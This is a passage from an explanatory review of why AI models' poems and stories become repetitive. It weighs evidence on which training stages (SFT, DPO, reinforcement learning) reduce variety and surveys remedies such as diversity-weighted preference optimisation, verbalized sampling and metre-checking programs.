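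Studies that count words can also differ in which words they include. Hamilton and Mimno chose their 11 words from candidates that at least half of the four models had used, which excluded any word that only one model used. This filter doesn't undermine the 88.3%. Matthews and Hamilton combined each model's five favourite words, so their list could include a word like "plea". Sil Hamilton worked on both studies, and the different selection methods partly explain their different emphasis.

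Both patterns appear within the same data. All the models Matthews and Hamilton studied overused "light", and each of the most frequent opening phrases, except Gemma's, appeared in at least two model families. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. Jiang and colleagues note that the number would be 1 if the models' answers were entirely separate, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. So even in the study that argues most strongly for convergence, the models' answers are closer to entirely separate than to fully mixed.

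The requests also differ between studies, so the measure is not the whole explanation. "Write a story" leaves everything to the model, which may favour the most obvious choices that models share. Matthews and Hamilton's prompts set a subject and usually a form, so much of the model's remaining choice was in wording. The evidence so far suggests that models share many of their first ideas and plots but differ more in favourite words and names. None of these studies tested this directly by measuring both ideas and wording in the same poems and comparing them with human poems.

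### Why one reader seldom notices

Even a model's strong habits are hard to notice in a few texts. The Ministral 3 family begins 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". If that rate is the same for every subject, someone who asks for three poems has only about an 8% chance of getting that opening more than once. Someone who asks for twenty will get it three or four times on average. If a thousand people ask for one poem each, about 168 will get the same opening, but none of them can tell unless they compare poems.

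Xu and colleagues suggest that this repetition helps explain why studies disagree about whether AI stories are creative. When an AI continuation of a Kafka story has a policeman tell the narrator to take the second left, the detail seems reasonably inventive to someone reading it for the first time, and stale only to someone who has seen it in many continuations.

Raters who compare answers in pairs have the same difficulty. A rater picking the better of two limericks, one with the dough pun and one without, can't know that the model has made the same pun for thousands of other users. If both limericks contain the pun, the choice provides no information about it. A standard reward model also scores each answer separately, so a pun that gets a high score once gets the same score even if the writing model uses it every time.

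## Which stage of training produces the sameness

If raters approve of the dough pun each time they see it, preference training could explain why a model keeps making it. But the model may already have been making the pun before any rater compared two of its limericks. To see how much of the sameness comes from rater preference, researchers compare checkpoints, the versions of a model that its developer saved after each stage of training.

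### A wrong diagnosis in 2022

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher who writes as Janus, examined OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older base model, spread its choices fairly evenly.

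Janus raised the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense. Janus also rewrote parts of an answer by hand, and the model usually still produced nearly the same ending.

Janus blamed RLHF for the sameness of text-davinci-002's output, including in the post's original title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had said only that it trained such models on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Raters therefore still influenced the model, because it learned to imitate answers they had rated highly.

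The later post also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It did not favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than those of the two trained models. Janus had also noticed that text-davinci-002 kept ending one comic story with the narrator walking out. The old base model ended the story in much the same way in six of ten attempts, although the low temperature of 0.3 made repetition more likely.

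One reader replied that this result contradicted hours of experience with poems. The reader said the RLHF model had produced only greeting-card sentiment when asked for *waka*, a traditional Japanese verse form, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its subjects and forms. The reader suggested that the test measured the wrong thing. A model can have many likely choices for each next word and still end every story with a wedding. The test's numbers came from a few prompts about integers, so they are weak evidence about poems either way.

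In a more systematic comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found less diversity after RLHF than after SFT. According to Skobelev and colleagues' account of the results, RLHF made summaries more alike, whether they were of the same text or of different texts. For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference. Because the comparison starts from the SFT model, it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

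### Four checkpoints continue the same stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one from each stage of training: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The team cut off human stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their sentences, and each checkpoint wrote five continuations of every opening. The team then compared these continuations with the rest of the original story.

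The stories came from three sources. *The New Yorker* published 3,023 of them between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection by 28 writers who worked from prompts in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

The first measure is how evenly a story moves between topics. The team turned each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A story that stays on one scene and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in equal steps. In the *New Yorker* originals, the average distance was 1.133 and the standard deviation was 0.117, which gives a score of about 0.10. The final model's continuations moved slightly further on average, at 1.167, but more evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.095 and a score of 0.08.

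| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from human level | – | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.6% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
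| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.245 | 0.406 | 0.532 | 0.516 |

Taken at face value, the first two rows show unevenness being lost in three nearly equal steps. The base model already falls 8 points short of the human writers, SFT widens the gap by about 7 points, DPO widens it by another 7, and RLVR leaves it unchanged.

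The base model's contribution is doubtful, though. When it continued stories from the 40% point, it scored 0.106, almost the same as the originals' 0.107. It fell short mainly near the ends of stories, scoring 0.075 against 0.100 at the 90% point. This may be because the base model often stopped early. Its continuations averaged 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the originals, and a standard deviation calculated from only a few jumps tends to be too low. But Li and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between length and unevenness, so this explanation remains a guess.

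How much of the drop in score comes from SFT and how much from DPO also depends on where the story was cut. When it was cut at the 40% point, the score fell by 0.008 at SFT and by 0.016 at DPO. When it was cut at the 90% point, DPO did not change the score.

### Emotion and style

To measure emotion, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to label each sentence with its main emotion. The base model's fiction had more than twice as much conflict as the human originals. SFT alone cut conflict to about half the human level. Surprise and curiosity were still above the human level after SFT, and DPO then roughly halved them. Fear and sadness did not fall in the same way, and both ended slightly above the human level.

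Li and colleagues reject the view that this is good editing, although an editor might also calm an overwrought draft. One of their arguments is that the final model ends up further from human writing than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly. The final model is 16.4 points above the human level, while the base model was 15.5 points below it. For conflict, the final model is closer to the human level, at 12.3 points away compared with 26.6 for the base model. Their stronger argument is that the final model writes less like *The New Yorker*, which edits its fiction professionally, than like the amateur sources.

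The classifier, which sorts sentences into four categories, agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on only 66% of test sentences. Li and colleagues calculate that random classification errors would make the human and model texts look more alike than they are, so the real gap could be larger.

The team measured style with an embedding designed to ignore a text's content. The base model's styles varied six times as much between stories as the human writers' did. After DPO, the variation was about half the human level. The final model also continued a *New Yorker* story and a StoryStar story in nearly the same style. The largest difference in style between any two of the three sources was 0.61 for the human texts and 0.01 for the model's continuations.

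That voice was closer to some kinds of human writing than to others. On the workshop stories, post-training brought the model's style closer to the originals, reducing the distance from 0.088 for the base model to 0.018 for the final one. Researchers who used only those stories might have concluded that post-training made the model write more like people.

Comparing one model with hundreds of writers exaggerates the model's sameness, because each writer brings a different style. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. Relative to the base model, variation in style was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR. The SFT and DPO versions received identical prompts and wrote at similar length, so neither prompts nor length can explain the fall from 0.83 to 0.37. This is the clearest sign in the study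 that DPO reduces variation in the style of fiction.

The team also compared base and finished versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In all three families and for all three sources, the finished version moved between topics more evenly and wrote fewer sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity. The changes in style were less consistent, and for both amateur sources Llama's style varied more after post-training. These comparisons skip the stages in between, so they can't show at which stage any of the changes happened.

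### The prompt changes too

The base model received only the opening of each story and continued it. The other three checkpoints received the opening in a chat message with instructions to continue the story in the same style and voice, up to its conclusion. Any difference between the base model and the SFT version could therefore come from the chat prompt as well as the training.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction in plain text before the opening. The scores below come from a matched set of *New Yorker* stories and differ slightly from the main results.

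| | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Conflict, surprise or curiosity | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

With the instruction, the base model's topic movement was almost as uneven as that of the human writers, who scored 0.101 on this set. Its earlier shortfall therefore looks like an effect of the bare prompt. Measured from the base model's score with the instruction, SFT accounts for two-thirds of the later fall in unevenness and DPO for one-third.

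For style, the instruction alone produced most of the drop that SFT had seemed to cause. It cut variation from 3.02 to 0.70 without any change to the model, and SFT lowered it only to 0.52. On the two amateur sources, the instruction made little difference to style. On StoryStar, SFT raised variation to 1.45 times the human level, and DPO then cut it to 0.31.

The control is imperfect because the base model received the instruction as ordinary text, while the others received it in the chat format they had learned. It still changes the account of the early stages considerably, but it does not affect the later comparison of SFT with DPO.

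### Sixteen stories for each prompt

A second study of the same model family attributes more of the loss of diversity to SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. For one task, each checkpoint wrote 16 stories for each of 500 story ideas from WritingPrompts, a dataset of fiction prompts. The study measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity of the stories' embeddings, so 0 means that all 16 stories have the same meaning.

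| Training route | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, which answers directly | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Think, which reasons first | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.540 | – | – | 0.523–0.546 |

On the Instruct route, SFT accounted for 78% of the total loss of diversity, DPO for 15%, and reinforcement learning for 7%. On the Think route, SFT accounted for 88%. The 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about seven completely different stories, and those from the finished models were as varied as two or three.

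The Think model's wording became more varied even as its stories became more alike in meaning. Its score on a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base version to 0.80 in the final version.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. GPT-4.1-mini rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, and a story that wanders or breaks off also adds to measured variety. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones. When they looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of checkable instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. Nobody can sort stories into correct and incorrect, so it is unknown how much of the variety lost in fiction was worth keeping.

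The models in the last row were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT or DPO. They kept almost all of their variety in fiction, but they won only about half of their comparisons with the base model, so their stories had not improved. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to make stories less varied when it rewards other tasks, such as mathematics and code, but this result is little evidence of what would happen if the reward came from readers.

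Karouzos and colleagues think that the examples used for SFT matter more than the method. The Think model learned from the answers of only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct model's SFT began from the narrowed Think version, and the variety of its stories rose slightly, from 0.240 to 0.276. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as only the Think set containing long passages of reasoning. The team did not train models that differed only in how many teachers they had.

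Suppressing the Think model's reasoning, to test whether it was making the stories alike, raised their diversity only from 0.199 to 0.245. Most of the narrowing therefore came from what the model had learned.

The two studies differ over DPO partly because they measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of whole stories and found that SFT halved the variety. Li and colleagues compared the style of continuations and found that DPO had the larger effect. It may be that SFT mainly affects what kind of story the model tells and DPO mainly affects the style. The studies also used different model sizes, temperatures and tasks, so this division is only a hypothesis. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier storytelling study by Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) in which DPO caused the steepest drop in variety.

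### Lighthouses in the training data

Researchers can also look for a model's habits in the examples it learned from, instead of comparing checkpoints. Hamilton and Mimno did this after collecting 20,000 stories, 5,000 from each of four models, with simple requests such as "Write a story". Eleven words appeared very often in these stories. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% contained the name Elias.

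These words are rare almost everywhere else. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 4.0 times in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data. It occurs 52.7 times per million in the fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data and 2,428 times in the generated stories. Post-training data is therefore the more likely source, but the name is about 46 times as frequent in the generated stories as in that data.

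Hamilton and Mimno then counted the post-training stories that contained at least one of the 11 words.

| Stage of Olmo 3's data | Stories | With one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The share rises at each stage, which could suggest that preference training taught the model to write about lighthouses. The counts don't trace such names to preference data, although Li and colleagues cite the study as having done so.

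Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each pair of the DPO data, although DPO learns from the contrast between accepted and rejected answers. If 8% of the rejected stories also featured Elias or a lighthouse, the labels would not push the model towards either. A rate of 2% among the rejected stories would push the model towards them, and a rate of 15% would push it away. Finding out which happened would require counting the rejected stories too.

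The share at the last stage, reinforcement learning, is even harder to interpret. The model gets rewarded for answers it writes itself, so a story in the dataset doesn't teach it the way an SFT example does. About 70% of the stories with these words were in the SFT data.

The kind of source may matter more than the stage. Only 2.6% of stories derived from WildChat, the collection of real conversations, contained one of the words, compared with 20.4% in a dataset built around instructions with several constraints. If later stages draw more heavily on material like the second dataset, the share would rise even if rater preferences had no effect.

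Hamilton and Mimno offer another explanation, which they did not test. Many of the stories in the post-training data are fan fiction or contain adult material. If training steers a model away from copyrighted characters and sex, a harmless story about a lighthouse keeper may be one of the few familiar ones left. The model would then repeat that story because training had discouraged the alternatives, even though nobody especially liked it.

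The missing experiment is to give each of the four Olmo 3 checkpoints the prompt "Write a story" a thousand times and count how often lighthouses appear. A sharp rise between the SFT and DPO checkpoints would greatly strengthen the case that preference training produces the sameness.

### Does imitation always narrow?

Since so much variety disappears during SFT, one might conclude that imitation itself makes models repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues show that it need not. They compare the collision probability of a model's answers, the chance that two of them match, with that of the answers it is learning to imitate. Call the true probabilities p, the model's probabilities q and the collision probability C. If one trained the model many times on fresh samples of the data, the average difference would be:

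E[C(q)] − C(p) = V + ‖b‖² + 2 p · b.

Here V is the total variance of the model's probabilities across training runs, and b is the model's average error for each answer. The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term can increase or reduce it, depending on whether the errors favour answers that were already common.

Three poems with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a collision probability of 0.38. If every training run produces a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, V is zero, the squared error is 0.02 and the last term is 0.06, so the collision probability rises to 0.46. If every run instead produces 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the squared error is again 0.02 but the last term is −0.06. The collision probability then falls to 0.34, which means the model's output is more varied than the writing it imitates.

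Skobelev and colleagues compared answers from four small instruction-tuned models with people's and found that the models could be either too repetitive or too varied. On survey questions, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as the human respondents did. On programming problems, the models' repetition ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models towards the human level from both sides. The team also proved that a model's collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) can't differ from that of the true distribution by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model.

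They did not test fiction, but the theorem applies to any kind of text. A model that imitates its examples closely will be about as varied as they are. Close imitation of hundreds of novelists preserves much of their variety, while close imitation of one or two chatbots reproduces their sameness. Olmo 3 may therefore have lost variety at SFT because it closely imitated a narrow set of examples.

### How much belongs to the raters

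Much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 happens before preference training begins, so preference training can't have caused it directly. SFT accounts for most of the loss of meaning in the 7B model's stories and removes most of the conflict from the 32B model's stories.

Raters may still have caused some of this sameness indirectly. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the Instruct models' SFT examples, and OpenAI had probably trained it on raters' preferences. If those preferences had made GPT-4.1's stories alike, Olmo 3 would learn the sameness by imitating them, and comparing checkpoints would make SFT look like the cause. The same problem affects text-davinci-002, which imitated answers that raters had scored highly, and Llama 3.1, whose unrequested rhymes could have come from examples that a reward model had picked.

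DPO then narrows the style further, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. But it isn't evidence that human readers wanted the narrower style, because the labels came from model size and GPT-4.1, not from people. Training on these labels may have favored a uniform voice that larger models share, and we can't tell from them whether typicality bias in human raters would have a similar effect.

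The share of a model's variety that DPO removes also varies between training routes. Averaged over Karouzos and colleagues' 15 tasks, DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity on the Instruct route and only 4% on the Think route, where SFT had left less diversity to remove. A developer with more varied SFT examples might therefore see a larger drop at DPO and blame the raters, even if the preference pairs were the same.

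The final stage of training adds little sameness in either study. Its rewards came from programs and a model, so it provides almost no evidence about human approval.

To isolate the raters' effect, one could start from a single SFT model and run DPO several times on the same pairs of stories. The labels would come from human readers in one run, a language model in another, and coin tosses in a third. Any narrowing in the coin-toss run would come from the method, and any extra narrowing in the human-reader run would come from the readers' taste.

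## Rewards and methods that restore variety or form

A remedy for sameness has to act at the stage of training that caused it. Better preference labels come too late to help much if the model became repetitive by imitating a narrow set of examples, and the preference stage may undo the benefit of more varied examples if raters' choices narrowed the model. Getting a model to follow a poetic form is a separate problem, because it can write varied limericks that all break the metre.

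### Varied meanings during fine-tuning

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) addresses the loss of variety caused by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During pretraining, the researchers pair documents with annotations about their meaning, so the model learns the range of meanings in its training text. Post-training then preserves the range of annotations while teaching the model to follow instructions.

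On a story-writing test, this method closed about 85% of the gap in diversity of meaning between a fine-tuned model and its base model, without lowering scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model had only 2.5 billion parameters, but the study found that ordinary SFT reduced diversity more in larger models, so they may need the method more. Developers must annotate the data before they train the base model, so they can't use the method to repair a finished chatbot.

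### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, change the preference stage. Ordinary DPO counts every preference pair equally. If most of the winning limericks about a baker contain the dough pun, most of the training pushes the model towards that pun. Chung and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by the winner's deviation, which is its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt:

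loss = −δ_A · log sigmoid(β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]).

Here A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one and δ_A is A's deviation. The rest of the formula is standard DPO. The team measured distance with embeddings of meaning, style or both. They then rescaled the deviations for each prompt so that the lowest was 0 and their sum equalled the number of answers.

Suppose four limericks have average distances of 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, and the first two make nearly the same pun. Subtracting 0.20 from each and scaling up the results gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Pairs won by either of the first two no longer count, and pairs won by the fourth count three times as much as pairs won by the third. A strange limerick that loses every comparison gains nothing, so the method still depends on readers' approval.

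The weights change the preference that the model learns. Suppose readers choose a common pun over a strange limerick 57% of the time, and each win counts as 1 for the pun and 3 for the limerick. The pun's weighted share is then 0.57 and the limerick's is 1.29, so the model learns as if readers preferred the limerick 69% of the time. This correction is useful if readers chose the pun only because it was familiar, but if the pun was funnier, the model learns to avoid a good joke.

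Chung and colleagues tested the method on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using Reddit votes to decide the winners. Each model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with both kinds of deviation, wrote stories almost as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. A reward model that predicted Reddit votes scored the Llama model's stories only slightly below those GPT-4o wrote when prompted for variety.

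Every model that the team trained on the Reddit stories, with or without the weights, wrote more varied stories than the chatbots in the comparison, so much of the advantage over GPT-4o probably comes from learning from many human writers rather than from the weighting. The comparison with ordinary DPO better isolates the effect of the weights.

| Judges' choice between two sets of four stories | Weighted DPO | Other model |
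|---|---|---|
| More diverse, against GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Contains the best story, against GPT-4o | 68% | 24% |
| More diverse, against ordinary DPO | 62% | 26% |
| Contains the best story, against ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% |

The judges found the remaining comparisons too hard to decide. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, so the weights increased variety without a clear change in quality. The judges were five of the paper's authors, but they did not know which model had written each set.

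Quality fell when the training data had at most four answers per prompt, probably because more of the winners then had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but removed some of the added variety.

Some of the variety may also come from ignoring the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," two of GPT-4o's four stories were about a newly crowned king whose beloved reassures him. The weighted model wrote about a young bear prince and a president, which are fresh readings of the line. It also wrote about a child who meets spirits while diving, and the summary of that story doesn't mention a king. Embedding distance doesn't distinguish an original response to a prompt from an irrelevant one.

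### Why diversity scores must allow for length

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the ordinary DPO loss but builds each pair from a rare, high-quality answer as the winner and a common, low-quality answer as the loser. In Chung and colleagues' comparison, DivPO usually produced slightly more variety than ordinary DPO but less than their weighting, and it often scored slightly higher for quality. It needs more data because it discards the answers it doesn't select.

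Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found a problem with selecting pairs in this way. Many measures of variety favour short texts, since writers repeat more words as a text gets longer. For example, if a 30-word limerick has 24 different words, its share of different words is 0.80. If a second limerick also has 24 different words out of 30, and ten of them appear in the first, the two together have 38 different words out of 60. The share falls to 0.63 even though the second limerick added 14 new words.

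When Deshpande and colleagues applied DivPO to short stories, the preferred stories in the training pairs were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write shorter stories rather than more inventive ones. ArmoRM, the reward model used to score quality, also gave slightly higher scores to shorter stories, whereas other studies found that reward models favoured longer text. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model's bias towards length will cancel out the diversity score's bias towards shorter stories.

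Their own method controls length directly. They asked a model for a five-sentence story containing three given words, then asked it to redraft the story with less repetition. The redraft became the winner of a training pair only if it was more varied than the first draft, scored higher with ArmoRM and differed in length by no more than five words. They generated 200,000 pairs of drafts per model and trained on 3,000 of them. The models' answers became more varied on four creative tasks, and their quality either fell slightly or rose. But ArmoRM is a doubtful filter for good stories, since it picked the preferred story in only about half of StoryRMB's four-way choices.

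A model can only redraft towards stories that it is still likely to write. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) therefore also uses answers from the base model, which has not yet lost its variety. The finished model rewrites these answers, and a filter removes any that are unsafe or ignore the instructions. The preference pairs then favour answers that add something different. The rewriting could bring back the chatbot's usual style, so this method may restore variety in plot better than in prose.

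### A reward model trained on screenwriters' choices

A reward model that misjudges stories will misdirect training even if the answers are varied. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tried to build a better one at the Chinese company Alibaba. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations but did not explain their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair and chose the better continuation. The team kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini's choice matched the screenwriter's and stayed the same when the order of the continuations was swapped.

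The reward model learned from these examples to analyse two stories before choosing one. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that matched the remaining screenwriters' labels or, for other pairs, the choice on which several chatbots agreed. They tested it on 500 new pairs that screenwriters had labelled.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Reasoning reward model, 32 billion parameters | 68.3% |
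| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Score-only reward model, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |

With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the score-only model did hardly better than chance. The reasoning model's lead over it is far too large to be sampling error.

The team then used the reasoning reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories. For each prompt, the model generated a group of stories. The system picked one at random as a reference and gave each of the others +1 if the reward model rated it better than the reference and −1 if not. People then compared stories for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and judged the rest ties. They also preferred the trained model's stories 62.7% of the time to those from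 a version trained the same way with the score-only reward model. Because only the reward model differs between these two versions, the result is good evidence that a more accurate reward model leads to stories people like better.

These comparisons measure preference between stories, not how much the model's stories resemble one another. A story's reward does not increase if it differs from the rest of its group, and exactly maximising even a perfect reward favours the most popular kind of story. The prompts also specified the characters, the earlier plot and an outline of the next events, which left the model few chances to repeat its usual plot. Its stories might look more repetitive if the prompt only asked for a story.

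### Asking in a different way

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory of typicality bias, also proposed verbalized sampling, a prompting method that users can apply to commercial models they can't retrain. For example, the user asks for five limericks about a baker, with a probability for each, instead of just one limerick. A program can then draw one of the five according to those probabilities.

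The idea is that the most typical answer to the first request is a particular limerick, while the most typical answer to the second is a list, and a good list contains different items. Having a program draw from the list may also help, since models are poor at choosing evenly among options.

In verbalized sampling, the model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each limerick. It also has to generate about five times as much text to deliver one limerick. Different users' lists can also resemble one another. If every list contains the dough pun and a program picks one of the five limericks with equal probability, about a fifth of users will still get that pun.

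Asking a model for variety may not be enough to produce it. Chung and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each new story very different from its previous ones, but its stories were still far less varied than the human ones.

More specific instructions can help with form. Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, first measured how AI poems differed from human ones. Human poets varied their line lengths and grammatical line endings more, and used fewer endings that spell out how one line connects to the next. Park and colleagues turned these differences into instructions for GPT-5.2. Five expert evaluators ranked 40 sets of three poems, each with one by a person, one by GPT-5.2 with the instructions and one by GPT-5.2 without them. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so the maximum was 80.

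The poems written with the instructions scored 45.0 on average, compared with 26.2 for those without and 48.8 for the human poems. Both AI versions had a human poem as a reference for content, and one instruction was to match that poem's length, which may account for some of the gain. The result shows that a prompt can make each poem less rigid, but not that the poems differed more from one another.

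### Changing the weights after training

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) adjusted a finished model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it, without training it further. They gave the model creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and plain ones, such as "Be precise". For each set of prompts, they scored every weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals reaching it. They then slightly enlarged the weights that ranked near the top for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones.

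The team tested the change on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One test asks a model to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Before the change, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all the words it gave, and "galaxy" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. The change cut that share to 15.3%. The team had chosen each model's settings based on its results on this test, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

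Two other tests used the same settings. Models suggested new uses for common objects and invented challenges for a game show, and 720 people rated the answers. Originality ratings rose by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, but people found the new uses for objects less useful.

The answers still had very similar meanings. The average similarity between a model's answers fell by only 2.4% for uses of objects and 5.5% for game-show challenges. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by about three percentage points, and slightly further when the team tried to protect the weights involved in factual answers. Lower factual accuracy might matter little for a limerick, but the team did not test poems or stories, so nobody knows whether the gain in originality would carry over to them.

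### A program as the judge of form

None of these methods makes a limerick scan, but a developer can train for that by using a program to compute the reward. The program can check rhymes by comparing the sounds from the last stressed vowel to the end of each line. It can also count the lines and syllables and estimate where the stresses fall.

The developer has to decide how to combine these checks. Suppose one in a hundred of the model's limericks is perfect. If only a perfect limerick earns a reward, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing one. In the other groups every limerick scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Giving a third of a point each for line count, rhyme and metre lets the model learn from partial success, but it may then master line count and rhyme and make no progress on metre.

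The program can't measure whether the joke is funny or the lines make sense. It may accept "dough" rhymed with "dough" unless the developer forbids repeated words, and a strict check of metre would reward monotonous rhythm. A formal reward also doesn't encourage variety, because the model earns full marks every time it repeats the same correct limerick.

One remedy is to use a program that checks the form, returning 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and multiply its result by a reward model's score. For example, a reward model might give 0.9 to a funny limerick with broken metre, 0.8 to a funny correct one and 0.4 to a dull correct one. The combined rewards are then 0, 0.8 and 0.4. The program enforces the form, and the reward model ranks the limericks that pass. The results are still limited by how well the reward model scores humour.

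No published work seems to test reinforcement learning with such a checker on English verse. *HaikuS2S* comes close, but it uses its syllable counter only to make the model try again, not to train it. The best results for metre come from a Sanskrit system and an Arabic one, neither of which used a reward.

### Metre in Sanskrit and Arabic

In *Chandomitra*, Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had models translate English prose into Sanskrit verse in the *anuṣṭubh* metre. A verse has four quarters of eight syllables each, and certain later syllables in each quarter must be heavy or light. Sanskrit spelling shows these weights, so a program can check them reliably.

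The team used the checker while the model was writing. At each step, the program takes the 25 most probable next tokens, discards any that would break the metre and uses the most probable one left. The table shows how often the verses were fully correct and gives an automatic score out of 100 for how close they came to the meaning of the English.

| System | Correct metre | Closeness of meaning |
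|---|---|---|
| NLLB translation model | 0.0% | 79.3 |
| NLLB with the checker | 92.6% | 65.0 |
| NLLB after fine-tuning on verse | 1.7% | 68.3 |
| NLLB after fine-tuning, with the checker | 99.9% | 64.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo after fine-tuning | 52.5% | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o, shown one example | 31.2% | 56.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the checker lowered NLLB's score for meaning by 14 points. Fine-tuning alone lowered it by 11, and adding the checker then lowered it by only about three more. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from turning prose into verse at all.

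Three doctoral researchers in Sanskrit found the metrically perfect verses weak. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the fine-tuned NLLB with the checker an average of 2.2 for poetic quality and 2.1 for meaning. Mistral-Nemo, which got the metre right only about half the time, received 3.9 and 3.8. The checker probably led to awkward grammar, because it tests only whether the next token fits the metre, not whether the sentence can continue well. But Mistral-Nemo is also about nine times as large as NLLB, and the evaluation covered only 40 samples, so the gap can't be attributed to the checker alone.

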